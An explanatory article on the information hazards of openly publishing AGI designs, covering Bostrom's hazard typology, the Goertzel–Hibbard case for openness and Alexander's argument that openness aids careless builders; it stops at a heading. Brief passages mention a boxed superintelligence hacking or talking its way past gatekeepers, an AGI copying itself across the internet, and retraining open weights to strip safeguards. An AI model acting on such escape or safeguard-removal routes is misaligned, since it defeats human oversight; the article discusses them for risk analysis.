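# Information hazards of openly publishing AGI designs and techniques

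## Who published AGI designs, and who objected

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to reason and learn across most domains at least as well as a human. In the 2000s a few people set out to build one, and some of them published their designs and code online for anyone to use. Others, who took the prospect of AGI just as seriously, thought this was a mistake. They were worried about what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an information hazard, which is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

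The two sides were arguing about what would happen once somebody came close to building an AGI, which nobody in the dispute had done. Goertzel and Pitt, who were building an AGI system themselves, still judged in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) that progress was too slow for practical work to get ahead of thinking about its ethics.

### The terms

The word "general" separates AGI from narrow AI, which does one kind of thing well, such as playing chess. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, credit the term to the researcher Mark Gubrud. They add that an AGI would have to cope with domains that are new to it, and that its intelligence need not resemble a human's. They draw a sharp line between narrow and general AI for simplicity, but the real border is blurry, so a rule against publishing "AGI research" would first have had to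 define which research it covered. Goertzel and Pitt describe a workshop where a dozen AGI experts tried to devise tests for progress toward AGI and reached no definite conclusion. The learning modules in Goertzel and Pitt's own AGI project also worked as narrow AI.

In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term "Friendly AI" for advanced AI designed to reliably benefit humans. Goertzel and Pitt complained that nobody had specified this goal precisely. Yudkowsky hoped for designs that could be proved friendly, either mathematically or by very tight verbal argument. Goertzel and Pitt doubted that anyone could prove this about a mind far more capable than our own.

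A hard takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI, too fast for people to respond. Sotala and Yampolskiy give three ways it could happen. Someone might find a conceptual breakthrough that lets AGIs run on far less hardware. AGIs might use fast computers to develop still faster ones. Or an AGI might become clever enough to rewrite its own software, with each improvement making the next one easier. Even if the first system were expensive, copies would be cheap. Publication clearly matters to the first route, because a paper could contain the breakthrough. The speed of takeoff also matters to any plan that relies on people noticing danger, since they would need time to act on what they noticed.

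Open development means building AGI with public code and designs, while closed development keeps them within the group doing the work. Goertzel and Pitt picture the closed extreme as a top-secret installation staffed by people chosen for their brilliance and moral uprightness, and the open extreme as a project like Linux, the operating system that programmers around the world develop in public. They ask whether anything meaningful lies between. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) suggests that plenty does, since it treats openness as having several separate dimensions, each a matter of degree. At the time, big companies were presenting their AI research at conferences and sometimes releasing the code. None had gone as far as Bostrom's limiting case, a lab with always-on webcams and microphones that let outsiders listen in on management meetings.

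### The parties

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000; it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute focused mainly on Friendly AI. It also ran the Singularity Summits, a series of conferences on the future of technology whose speakers included people who disagreed with the institute.

One of those people was Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who ran the company Novamente. In 2008 Novamente and the Singularity Institute provided the seed money for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that started from Novamente's software. Its developers applied it to game characters, robots and conversation. The institute later became the best-known organisation urging caution about AGI research. Goertzel held the title of Director of Research there, but in a 2010 essay carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies,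 he recalled that OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The Singularity Institute's support faded after a change of leadership, and by 2012 the institute preferred closed development.

In the same essay, Goertzel describes the objection he faced, which was the "Scary Idea" that progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race against its will. He wrote that anyone who fully accepts this idea should stop working on practical AGI projects and stop publishing papers on the theory of how to build them. After he wrote a blog post about OpenCog, commenters told him they hoped the project would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody.

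This is an opponent's paraphrase, so it needs some care. Goertzel said he put the argument together himself because he could not find a clear statement of it anywhere, and he acknowledged that the most extreme commenter probably had no direct tie to the institute. He also did not think AGI was safe. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, though very unlikely before some system had obviously matched a highly intelligent human. He worried a lot more about "nasty humans" getting hold of early AGIs and using them for mass destruction, even though he was giving others access to his own work.

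*Open Source AI*, a 2008 paper by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues for publishing AI designs openly, partly because he feared that a small group could use AI to rule everyone else. He also drew on his experience with Vis5D, by his account the first open-source system for 3-D visualization, which he released in 1989. He had some fears before the release, but none came true, and users were generous and helpful. He admits that this evidence is anecdotal, and it is also a weak test of the risks of openness, because few people could do much damage with graphics software. Hibbard expected gradual progress to human-level AI, then perhaps years or decades before any explosive increase in intelligence, because a mind needs time to learn from the world.

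Bostrom studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and did not build AGI himself. Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or something comparably final, and he counted AGI among the possible causes. In 2010, Goertzel named him among the thinkers who knew the Singularity Institute's views well but did not accept the Scary Idea.

### The hope and the worry

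Supporters of open development hope that if AGI work is done in public, enough people will be watching for someone to notice a dangerous project in time to stop it. Part of this hope comes from open-source programming, where Linus's law holds that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Goertzel and Pitt cite the law and add that closed projects rarely get criticism of the same quality. Another part is a political attitude, which Goertzel's essay *Happy Goldfish Bowl to You, to Me, to Everyone* (2009) expresses about surveillance rather than AGI projects. It argues that if advanced technology is going to let anyone spy on people, it is better that everyone can, since that at least "lets the watched watch the watchers". *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) later gave the fullest version of the argument. Hibbard expected the first human-level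 AIs to need so much computing power and contact with the world that secret ones would be hard to hide, and he wanted governments, backed by overwhelming public opinion, to find and stop them. This goes well beyond Linus's law, which applies to projects that have opened their code, because it requires governments to find projects that are hidden.

Publishing AGI designs openly also makes them available to careless builders, who take too few precautions, and to hostile ones, who intend harm. Either can take the public work and continue in private, publishing nothing in return and avoiding the public scrutiny that openness was supposed to provide. Advocates of openness knew this. Hibbard wrote in 2008 that open-source AI might help "malicious and incompetent people" build harmful systems, and Goertzel and Pitt imagined terrorists making their own version of an open AGI project. Others raised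 the objection too. When Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues gathered signatures for AI development that would be as open and transparent as possible, commenters were alarmed at the thought of AGI designs and code in the hands of the general public, as Goertzel reported in *Transparent AGI* (2016). The two sides disagreed about how much this danger weighs against the dangers of secrecy.

### Bill Joy's call to give up some research

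A version of the worry had reached a large audience before OpenCog existed, when the magazine *Wired* published Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in April 2000. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had written an early version of the Unix operating system, so he was an unlikely critic of technology. His essay of about 20,000 words discussed genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, including superintelligent machines that might compete with humans for resources.

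Joy argued that nuclear weapons had stayed in the hands of governments because they take large facilities and rare raw materials. The new technologies would need neither, he wrote: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them" (quoted in Markoff, 2000). Small groups or even individuals could then cause accidents and abuses. Many of these technologies could also copy themselves, so one release might spread without further help. And companies were leading the work, whereas armed forces had controlled many of the dangerous technologies of the past.

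Joy concluded that the only realistic course was "relinquishment", which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He cited the US government's decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. He thought relinquishment would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics, but told Markoff he doubted that anyone could restrain the commercial world.

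Relinquishment is more drastic than secrecy because nobody does the research, while closed development lets a chosen group continue. Critics of open AGI shared Joy's premise that knowledge alone is enough to build a dangerous technology, but that premise may not hold for AGI. If Hibbard was right that only a few institutions would have the computing power for the first human-level AI, knowing the design would not be enough to build it.

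The replies to Joy mostly criticized relinquishment itself. Max More, whose Extropy Institute promoted the use of technology to go beyond human limits, responded in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) by placing Joy in a long line of theocrats and autocrats who had attacked the pursuit of knowledge. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) took the threats seriously but accused technological prophets of "tunnel vision" that overlooked the ways a society tempers its technologies. Goertzel thought relinquishment would never happen.

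Critics also tended to remember Joy's views as harsher than they were in print. In *Not Giving Up*, Cascio (2011) recalled debating Joy on the radio and described him as convinced that these technologies would cause our extinction unless we gave them up entirely. But when Markoff asked Joy in 2000 whether a technological species could expect to survive, he answered yes, "but not without additional care".

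### What a project can publish

"Publishing AGI" can mean releasing any of several things, and a reader can do more with some of them than with others.

- A general idea. One example is that a program able to understand its own source code could improve it, get better at improving it, and so speed up. Anyone can repeat this in a sentence, and nobody can build anything from the sentence alone.
- An architecture, meaning a plan of the system's parts and how they work together. OpenCog's public design describes a network that stores knowledge, a way of reasoning under uncertainty, and a goal system that derives smaller goals from a few top ones. A plan can be public and still useless in practice. Goertzel sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might lead to provable safety, and it needed far too much computing power for anyone to build.
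- Source code, which a stranger can run, change and continue as a separate version, or "fork". Goertzel and Pitt foresaw how this could go wrong. One team might use OpenCog to build an "AGI Nanny", a system to police the world against premature AGI, while a rival team used a fork of the same code to rush toward a self-improving one.
- Trained weights, the numbers that a learning system arrives at through training. Someone who has them can run the finished system without paying to train it. A developer can release the weights and still keep back the training method and the data, a practice that goes by the name of open weights.
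- A demonstration, which shows that a system works and need not explain how. Goertzel and Pitt wrote of a possible "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that would make it plain to the public and to politicians that human-level AGI was within reach. Even if some nations then banned the technology, they expected others to press on eagerly.

Bostrom's 2017 list overlaps with this one. He names source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, but does not list weights separately. A group can be open about one of these and silent about the rest. The Singularity Institute wrote at length about the goals an AGI should have, but outsiders could not tell how far it had got with a design. So when Goertzel claimed in 2010 that GOLEM came closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the institute's researchers had come up with, he limited the claim in the next sentence to work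 they had made public.

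## Bostrom's kinds of information hazard, applied to AGI research

Releasing source code carries different risks from announcing that a system works. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) names many of these differences. The paper sorts the ways true information can do harm into more than thirty kinds, from bomb blueprints to spoiled film endings, most of them unrelated to AI. Its central definition goes back at least to a draft from 2009, the year after OpenCog began.

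Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" that could cause harm or help someone cause it. This includes an AGI design that its inventor keeps private, since someone might steal it. The definition requires only a risk, so nobody has to have been harmed yet. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, adds that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. Where people have no specific reason to expect harm and just think there might be some, the group prefers "potential information hazard", because otherwise "information hazard" could end up covering all of biology.

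The restriction to true information makes the definition hard to apply to AGI research. If a careless builder uses a public design because its author mistakenly called it safe, the builder is acting on a falsehood, so that part of the danger falls outside the definition. And in 2009 nobody could say which AGI designs would work. If a design was a dead end, the claim that it led to AGI was false, and publishing it created an information hazard only to the extent that some of its parts were sound.

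Calling something an information hazard doesn't settle whether to suppress it. Bostrom catalogued the harms of information and deliberately didn't weigh them against its benefits. He thought it is often best to ignore the hazard, because people may gather and share too little information even after allowing for the harms. For hazards that do need a response, he lists milder options than secrecy, such as putting less effort into finding certain things out, releasing more information if the danger comes from partial knowledge, or choosing a safer format.

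Bostrom's definition covers both harm to the person who learns the information and harm to everyone else. The dispute over AGI designs is almost entirely about harm to everyone else. In everyday use, though, some people use "infohazard" only for information that hurts whoever learns it. Conjecture, an AI company, complained in its internal policy that the word also gets used for information that makes collective destruction more likely if it spreads. The company's own concern is information that speeds up the arrival of AGI. The LessWrong post *Don't share information exfohazardous on others' AI risk* uses a separate word, "exfohazard", for information that is harmless for an individual to know but dangerous if widely known, and its chief example is insights into making AI more capable.

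### How the information gets across

Bostrom first sorts hazards by how the information travels, which he calls the mode of transfer. There are six modes.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. For AGI, this includes working source code and trained weights. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, from which a well-prepared developer can work out the details. One of Bostrom's examples is growing bacteria along a gradient of antibiotic so that they evolve resistance. He also includes the mere demonstration that something is possible, because someone who knows that a goal can be reached is more likely to try for it and to succeed.

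An attention hazard can arise even when all the relevant information is already public. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, and anyone who points to the potent ones shortens that search. Bostrom worried that this applies to defensive work too. If a country talks mostly about defending itself against viruses, it suggests to its enemies that viruses are a good weapon.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, give two cases where this seems to have happened. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that they thought such weapons were useful, and went on to develop and use them in the Second World War. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own program. These cases are a problem for critics of open AGI work, because warning that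 a method is dangerously powerful also publicizes its power.

The remaining modes are easier to overlook. A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy, such as a firm's internal processes or a bad role model. How an AGI lab divides its work might be worth as much to a rival as its code. A lab that succeeds while cutting corners also sets an example for others to do the same.

A signaling hazard comes from what an act reveals about the person doing it. Bostrom's example is a subject that attracts crackpots. Serious academics avoid it for fear of looking flaky, or they add needless formalism and expensive equipment to their work because crackpots find these harder to imitate. He doesn't mention AGI here, but the example applies to it. If writing about the dangers of AGI marks a researcher as a crank, the most capable people will avoid the problem, and the risk will come from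 too little publication.

The last mode, the evocation hazard, comes from how information is presented. A vivid account can provoke feelings that a dry one would not. For example, a stirring story about the first team to build AGI might attract careless builders whom a technical report on the same system would not.

### Enemies, rivals and everyone else

Bostrom classifies information hazards by the harm they cause as well as by mode, so one release can have a label from each classification. If a hostile army steals a blueprint, the blueprint is a data hazard by mode and an enemy hazard by effect.

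An enemy hazard arises when an enemy, or a potential one, gets stronger by learning something. A country's own research can create this hazard if the country invents a weapon, spies obtain the plans, and an enemy later uses the weapon against it in war. Bostrom suggests that the United States might do well not to pursue electromagnetic pulse weapons aggressively, because it depends on electronics more than its adversaries do.

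A competitiveness hazard is similar, except that the rival needn't wish anyone harm. Bostrom's example is a job applicant who loses to someone who knew more. A company guards against this hazard when it hides its AGI code so that other companies can't sell the same product. It may say its motive is safety, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the motive is safety or competition.

The development hazard matters most for AGI. It arises when progress in a field gives people new technological, organizational or economic capabilities that can have bad consequences regardless of who the current rivals are. Bostrom distinguishes it from the adversarial kinds by the source of the harm. A technology poses an enemy or competitiveness hazard if it is dangerous because it would strengthen one's enemy or rival relative to oneself. It poses a development hazard if it would probably cause a severe accident,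 or if it lends itself to abuse by a wide range of people, groups or states. He admits the line is somewhat vague and that some technologies fall on both sides.

On this test the careless builder is a development hazard, because an AGI that escapes its maker's control is bad for everyone, including the maker, whatever country the maker comes from. A hostile builder could be either a development hazard or an enemy hazard. A government that keeps its code from a particular foreign army is guarding against an enemy hazard. Goertzel's worry about "nasty humans" getting hold of early AGIs was about a development hazard, since he had no particular enemy in mind.

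Development hazards are also hard to isolate. Bostrom notes that AI researchers may draw on neuroscience, probability theory and semiconductor physics, and that general economic growth supports all of these fields. Even medical advances that save infants can bring risks, such as overpopulation. He adds that a risk of this kind doesn't make a development bad on balance. A ban on publishing AGI designs would therefore cover only part of what brings AGI closer, and the rest would include much that few people would want to stop.

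A norm hazard works through people's expectations of one another. Honest people do well in a society with little corruption but get exploited in a very corrupt one, so true information about how others behave can tip a society from a good arrangement into a bad one. If several AGI groups test their systems carefully because each believes the others do, a true report that the leading group has stopped testing could lead the rest to stop as well, even though it contains no technical details. Advocates of open development would want this report to come out because it exposes a dangerous project.

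### The "artificial intelligence hazard" is something else

In Bostrom's typology, an "artificial intelligence hazard" is the danger from a program that is a threat because of its cleverness, more than any machinery it starts out with. Bostrom contrasts it with a robot hazard, such as an autonomous vehicle loaded with missiles. His example of the AI kind is a superintelligence that can only exchange text with human gatekeepers and still hacks or talks its way out. This entry doesn't cover the risk of publishing AGI research, because the danger it describes would exist even if the program's builders had never published anything.

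Bostrom's layout makes the mistake easier to make. His table lists the artificial intelligence hazard under "information system hazard", along with network failures and the misuse of databases, but his text excludes it except in special cases, such as a computer virus infecting an AI's operating system. LessWrong Wiki's *Information hazard* entry probably added to the confusion by choosing this hazard from his list as its sample definition.

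Bostrom explains that AI risks enter the scheme in another way, as the risks of any other potentially dangerous technology do. When research is published, they enter mainly as a development hazard. A paper that helps someone build an AGI is an information hazard because of the harm the AGI might then do.

### Five disclosures from one project

Suppose a small team has a program that learns unfamiliar tasks much better than any other, and doesn't know how to make a stronger version safe. The danger of publishing depends on what the team publishes and who reads it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether readers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. The paper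 is mostly about deliberate misuse, but an appendix suggests extending the approach to negligent users, which could include careless AGI builders.

If the team releases its source code, the release is a data hazard and, by effect, a development hazard, since anyone can run the program. Code helps weaker groups most, because strong ones could rebuild it from a good paper. Withholding the code would therefore keep weak groups out and slow strong ones down for as long as rebuilding takes, which may not be long. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI withheld the trained weights of its larger GPT-2 text generators, and two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version.

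An architecture paper is an idea hazard that gradually becomes a data hazard as it gives more detail. Its most dangerous readers are strong groups that lack only the insight. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, where a piece is less hazardous when more of the other pieces are unknown, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. A published plan for an AGI might be harmless while nobody knows how to make its learning module work, but a serious hazard ten years later when somebody does, and by then it is too late to unpublish it. Secrecy may achieve the most with architecture papers, provided the idea is rare. It achieves little if a dozen groups are about to have the same idea, although Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept this as an excuse for publishing. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

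Showing what a program can do creates an information hazard even if the team keeps the method private. Bostrom counted the bare demonstration that something is possible among his examples of an idea hazard. A rival who was unsure whether to spend ten years on the problem now knows that a solution exists, and may guess the approach from what the program is good at. To prevent this, the team would have to hide the demonstration too, but then governments and safety researchers wouldn't learn how close AGI was.

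Next, the team could publish a list of problems it hasn't solved. If every problem on it is already in the literature, the list is an attention hazard, because it adds the team's judgement about which problems matter. That judgement is more useful from a team with a working system than from a stranger. Anyone who wants to get ahead could use a list of obstacles to making the program stronger to decide what to work on. A list of ways the program might escape control could help a hostile builder cause damage, but a careless builder doesn't want that and might take more care after reading it. Withholding a list of safety problems could therefore hinder hostile builders but leave careless ones more dangerous.

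Finally, the team could announce that it has found something important but won't say what. The refusal draws attention to the subject, and it is also a signaling hazard because it reveals that the team believes it has something powerful. *Exploring the Streisand Effect*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this "counterproductive secrecy". The team is already withholding the result, so the only other thing it could withhold is the announcement. If an organisation is quiet about everything, each silence reveals less, although its general secrecy may itself make people curious.

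### When hiding something advertises it

Bostrom thinks clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The phenomenon was later named after the singer Barbra Streisand. She tried to restrict online views of her home, and many more people looked at it than if she had done nothing, according to Jansen and Martin's *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (2015).

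It is hard to know how often suppression backfires, because people mostly don't hear about the cases where it works. *Spycatcher* and the Streisand case are famous because suppression failed. *Exploring the Streisand Effect* estimates that backfires rarely get big enough to make the general news, and notes that almost none of the vast number of takedown requests sent to Google cause a significant fuss.

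That is less reassuring for AGI than it sounds, because a scandal would only have to reach the few people who can build on an AGI design. The essay also describes a diving company that sued the owners of a scuba forum over claims that its equipment was unsafe. The national press ignored the story, but scuba divers, the people the company cared about, paid attention. The people who can build on an AGI design are also likely to follow the same forums and go to the same conferences.

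Lewis and colleagues would rather people judge the hazard before doing an experiment. They point out that a loud argument over whether a result should have been published draws attention to the result, and that bad actors can learn from it which approaches experts fear. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier presented work at a conference in Malta on making H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. An American advisory board then recommended against publishing the papers, and the dispute drew in governments and the World Health Organization.

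Nobody can check a decision to withhold research if they don't know it was made. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, fears that researchers will use information hazards as an excuse to hide whatever suits them. He proposes a public log where researchers would record the category of each thing they withhold, when they will reconsider, and who signed the decision. He believes this would let others challenge the decision without undermining the restriction.

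He is probably right about data hazards, because knowing that a set of trained weights exists doesn't help anyone reconstruct it. His claim is more doubtful for idea hazards. If a log entry says that a lab has withheld a training method because it makes systems much more capable, rivals learn where to look. The log makes refusals to publish visible by design, and it reveals most when the idea itself is the secret.

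### Why a bigger lead may leak faster

Even a team that keeps its research secret will leak some of it, and it may leak faster the further ahead it gets. Bostrom suggests this about military research. A country with a big technological lead might invest in more research for safety, expecting its discoveries to leak eventually but new ones to keep it ahead. This assumes that leaks don't speed up as the lead grows. They might, and perhaps no country can keep its secrets once it is more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its enemy.

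As a hypothetical example, suppose the leader has generation 5 and its rival has generation 4. If the leader produces a new generation every four years, then after twelve years the leader has generation 8 and the rival has 7. If it produces one every two years, the leader has 11 and the rival has 10. The lead is one generation in both cases, so the extra research only moves both countries three generations further on, maybe to weapons that make war much more destructive.

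Bostrom gives no formula, but suppose the leader advances at rate *r*, the rival advances at rate *s* through its own work, and leaks close a gap of size *L* at rate *λ(L)*. The gap stops changing when *λ(L)* = *r* − *s*. If *λ* rises steeply with *L*, a higher *r* barely widens the gap, but once it settles both sides advance at the higher rate.

He adds that the technology may have a ceiling. Once the leader reaches it, everyone else catches up. A leader that wants to stay ahead for as long as possible may therefore do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead.

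This is a problem for a closed AGI project that hopes to race ahead and then use its lead to work on safety. If leaks grow with the lead, racing gains the project no extra time and brings careless rivals closer to AGI sooner. The idea is a weak argument for openness, however, because publishing a design gives away the whole lead at once. Bostrom presents it only as a possibility and gives no measurements. The effect would also matter much less in a hard takeoff, which could be over before anything leaked.

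### What a list of harms leaves out

Bostrom's typology lists harms, but information that can do harm is often also needed for protection. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins didn't neutralize, so they kept its genetic sequence out of the public databases. According to Lewis and colleagues, this severely limited how many groups could work on a countermeasure. When other laboratories did get strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about how different the sequence was and whether the antitoxins worked, so the secrecy had also made it harder to find out that the danger was smaller than it looked.

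In AI too, an information hazard can prevent people from assessing the risks they should weigh before deciding what to publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists information hazards among the reasons nobody can estimate very accurately how much AI raises chemical and biological risks. A study of how much an AI system helps people make a weapon might be harmful to share and might break the law. Researchers often test systems on harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, but large uncertainties remain.

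Shevlane and Dafoe also consider whether publication helps defenders more than attackers, which Bostrom's categories don't cover. Publishing a software flaw often improves security because programmers can fix the flaw within weeks and send the fix to everyone. Publishing a way to enrich uranium doesn't, because there is no adequate defence against a nuclear bomb. They tentatively conclude that for a significant fraction of AI research, publication helps attackers more than defenders. They also note that a key remedy for accidents is to fix the technology itself. So whether to publish an unsafe AGI design depends partly on whether other people could make it safe before somebody ran it.

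Researchers also have options besides publishing everything or nothing. Navaie proposes four levels: full release, release with dangerous parts blacked out, access for vetted outsiders, and release after a delay. He wants researchers to separate evidence about a system from the means of building it, as drug companies do when they publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how to synthesize the drug. An AGI team could similarly publish its safety tests and failures but withhold its code. This works less well when a test result is so impressive that it amounts to a demonstration.

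### Two responses, and an argument for openness

Bostrom ends with two opposed responses and doesn't choose between them. One is to stop treating the pursuit of truth as beyond question. People would ask which areas of knowledge to support, which to leave alone, and which to hold back. Scholars tend to think well of their own field, so outsiders would need a say, perhaps through democratic processes. He cites Bill Joy's call for relinquishment as a well-known example. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a system in the same spirit, where high-risk organisations would submit their results to an authority before publishing them. The authority would check, possibly with automated classifiers, that the work isn't restricted research.

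The other response emphasizes the great benefits that free inquiry has brought and the dangers of curbing it. Its supporters can accept that true information sometimes does harm, as long as they maintain that we are better off with free inquiry on balance. They may also hope for a society so transparent that everyone, including those in power, is constantly watched, which is close to what Goertzel wanted in his goldfish bowl essay. Bostrom lends them some support by noting that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and he quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on what insiders gain from secrecy.

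Bostrom then remarks that perhaps the strongest reason for uncompromising openness is itself a kind of information hazard, called a norm hazard. The norms of seeking the truth and reporting it honestly are valuable and fragile. If people make an exception whenever it's convenient, others see this and make the next exception more easily. So someone who insists on publishing everything can accept that information hazards exist, and may be relying on one. This would explain why a reasonable person might publish an AGI design even when the case for withholding that particular design looks slightly better.

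The strength of the argument depends on how fragile the norms are. Bostrom's own introduction gives some reason to doubt that they are fragile, since it lists exceptions that everybody accepts, such as trade secrets, patient anonymity, and keeping jurors from hearing things that would bias them. Scholarship has survived all of these. But what counts as AGI research is much less clear than what counts as a patient's name, and an exception is most likely to weaken the norm when researchers can stretch it to fit whatever they would rather not share.

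## The argument that publication helps careless builders more than it exposes them

Someone can value free inquiry highly and still think AGI designs should be an exception. The best-known case for this is Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?*, published on his blog Slate Star Codex in December 2015. A group of Silicon Valley figures had just announced OpenAI and promised to make its work available to everyone, and the essay objected to that plan.

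Alexander imagined a race between two builders. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could get out of control and destroy the human race, and he is willing to test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race because he skips years of testing. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair, with the smartest researchers seeing the danger and joining Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good's team publishes its work while it is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on, so the most careless person in the world decides how fast AI research goes.

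The argument has five premises:

1. Publishing AGI designs lets more groups build an AGI, or lets them build it sooner.
2. Some of those groups are careless or hostile.
3. They can take the published capability and leave out the precautions.
4. A closed project can read open work while showing nothing of its own, so openness exposes only the projects that choose to be open.
5. A single failure may be irreversible.

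If all five are true, publication gives the most dangerous projects a lot of help and very little scrutiny.

### More builders, or earlier ones

Bostrom gives a reason to expect that publication will let more developers work close to the state of the art. If everyone has the same algorithms or source code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data.

The need for computing power may still keep most people from building AGI. In a post about its early history, OpenAI (2024) recalled realizing in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of it, at a cost of billions of dollars a year. A published design is therefore useful only to those who can pay for that, such as rich companies and governments, which aren't necessarily careful.

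A more serious objection is that other people might have found the same result anyway. If a team publishes a method that its competitors would have discovered within a year, the competitors can build AGI at most a year sooner, and the gain is smaller if something else was holding them up. The harm from publishing is then limited to the harm from losing that time. For example, if safety research lowers each builder's risk of disaster by half a percentage point a year, a paper that saves a builder six months adds a quarter of a point to that builder's risk. Bostrom expected slightly more openness to have at most a modest influence on the speed of AI development.

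This argument supports publishing a result that many people are about to find, but it is weak for a rare insight and doesn't cover groups that would never have found the result themselves. Even a few months could matter a great deal if Dr. Good needed them for testing. Bostrom also expected safety work to be fairly open whatever happens, so a general increase in openness would speed up safety work less than the rest of AI research. Publication could also hasten AGI indirectly. One participant in the online discussion *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad* suggested that open models lead to more capability research, then to more profitable products, then to more investment, which is plausible but speculative.

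### Who the extra builders would be

When OpenAI launched, the journalist Steven Levy asked its co-chairs whether they would be empowering "Dr. Evil". Sam Altman answered that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor, much as Hibbard had expected good builders to beat bad ones. Alexander, in his Slate Star Codex post, worried instead about builders who intended no harm but lost control of their AI. He would count it as a victory if anyone, even a villain, could control the first superintelligence.

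The best evidence against the second premise concerns hostile builders. Goertzel and Pitt point out that there are many terrorist groups, yet they make little use of the public knowledge about many very dangerous technologies. They think this is because people who join terrorist groups tend to be unable to turn published research into a working system. They admit that they can't estimate how much protection this gives. Alexander made a similar point about biological weapons in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), noting that the median attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups killed no one.

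None of this applies to careless builders, who may be excellent engineers. A careless builder can have money, a good team and a respectable reason for building an AGI, but skip the safety work because a competitor is close behind. Bostrom argues that if enough developers are near the state of the art, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. So the premise holds up well for careless builders and less well for hostile ones, at least until building an AGI takes no skill.

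### Leaving out the precautions

A team could publish its precautions together with its design. A careless builder who downloads both has no particular reason to delete the precautions, and may end up with a safer system than he would have built alone.

A developer could also publish only some of the code. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna wrote that releasing everything needed to run an AGI would be "extremely unsafe", especially before thorough testing, because anyone with enough computing power could run it and it might copy itself across the internet. She also opposed keeping everything secret, and in *Clopen AI* (2016) she suggested publishing the objective function, the code that defines what the system is trying to achieve, and withholding the optimization code that achieves it. The public could then check what the system was aiming for without being able to run it.

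Her proposal would work best for an AGI whose goals are written down in one place. If a system learns its goals during training, the published objective may not show what they are.

A different problem with publishing the precautions is that some of them aren't code. Dr. Good's main precaution is testing, and his tests apply only to the version he tested. If Dr. Amoral downloads that version and makes it ten times bigger, nobody has tested the result. Alexander thought it would be very hard to test an AI about as clever as a cow and be confident that it would stay stable up to superhuman intelligence. Other people can also remove safeguards that a developer trains into a model. Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten that the creator of an open-weights model can train it not to hack, but anyone can download the weights and retrain it to hack.

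A careless builder will probably skip precautions that take time or make the system worse at its job, and keep the rest. A hostile builder will remove any that get in the way. How much the third premise matters therefore depends on how much safety precautions turn out to slow builders down or weaken their systems.

### Information flows one way

Altman told Levy that everything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone, but added: "If you take it and repurpose it you don't have to share that." A closed project can therefore combine everything the open projects know with its own discoveries, which the open projects can't use. Nobody outside the closed project can inspect its mistakes.

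A licence could require people who build on open code to publish their changes, as some open-source licences do in certain circumstances. But a hostile builder would ignore the licence, and nobody can enforce it against a project they don't know about.

The good record of open-source software is also weaker evidence than it looks. Organizations with something to hide are the least likely to publish their code, so open projects may behave well partly because of who chooses to be open. And when an open project goes wrong, its users can fork it and carry on with a better version, but a fork doesn't protect anybody from an AGI that someone else is running.

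Hibbard replied to Alexander in 2016. He accepted that open source might help Dr. Amoral build a secret system, but he relied on governments to stop such systems and thought AI itself would be good at finding them. He also hoped that the best developers would refuse to work on secret projects. He wanted the public to react as it did to the scandal over Volkswagen, which used trade secrecy to hide what its emissions software did.

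This would be a strong reply if it worked, because it would expose the closed projects too. But governments can look for large secret projects whether or not the careful groups publish their designs. Publication would have to add something, such as a public that is used to openness and angry when it is missing. Volkswagen's secret came out without anyone publishing the code, but only after the company had been selling the cars for years. A government that took that long to discover a careless AGI project might be too late.

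### Whether one failure would be final

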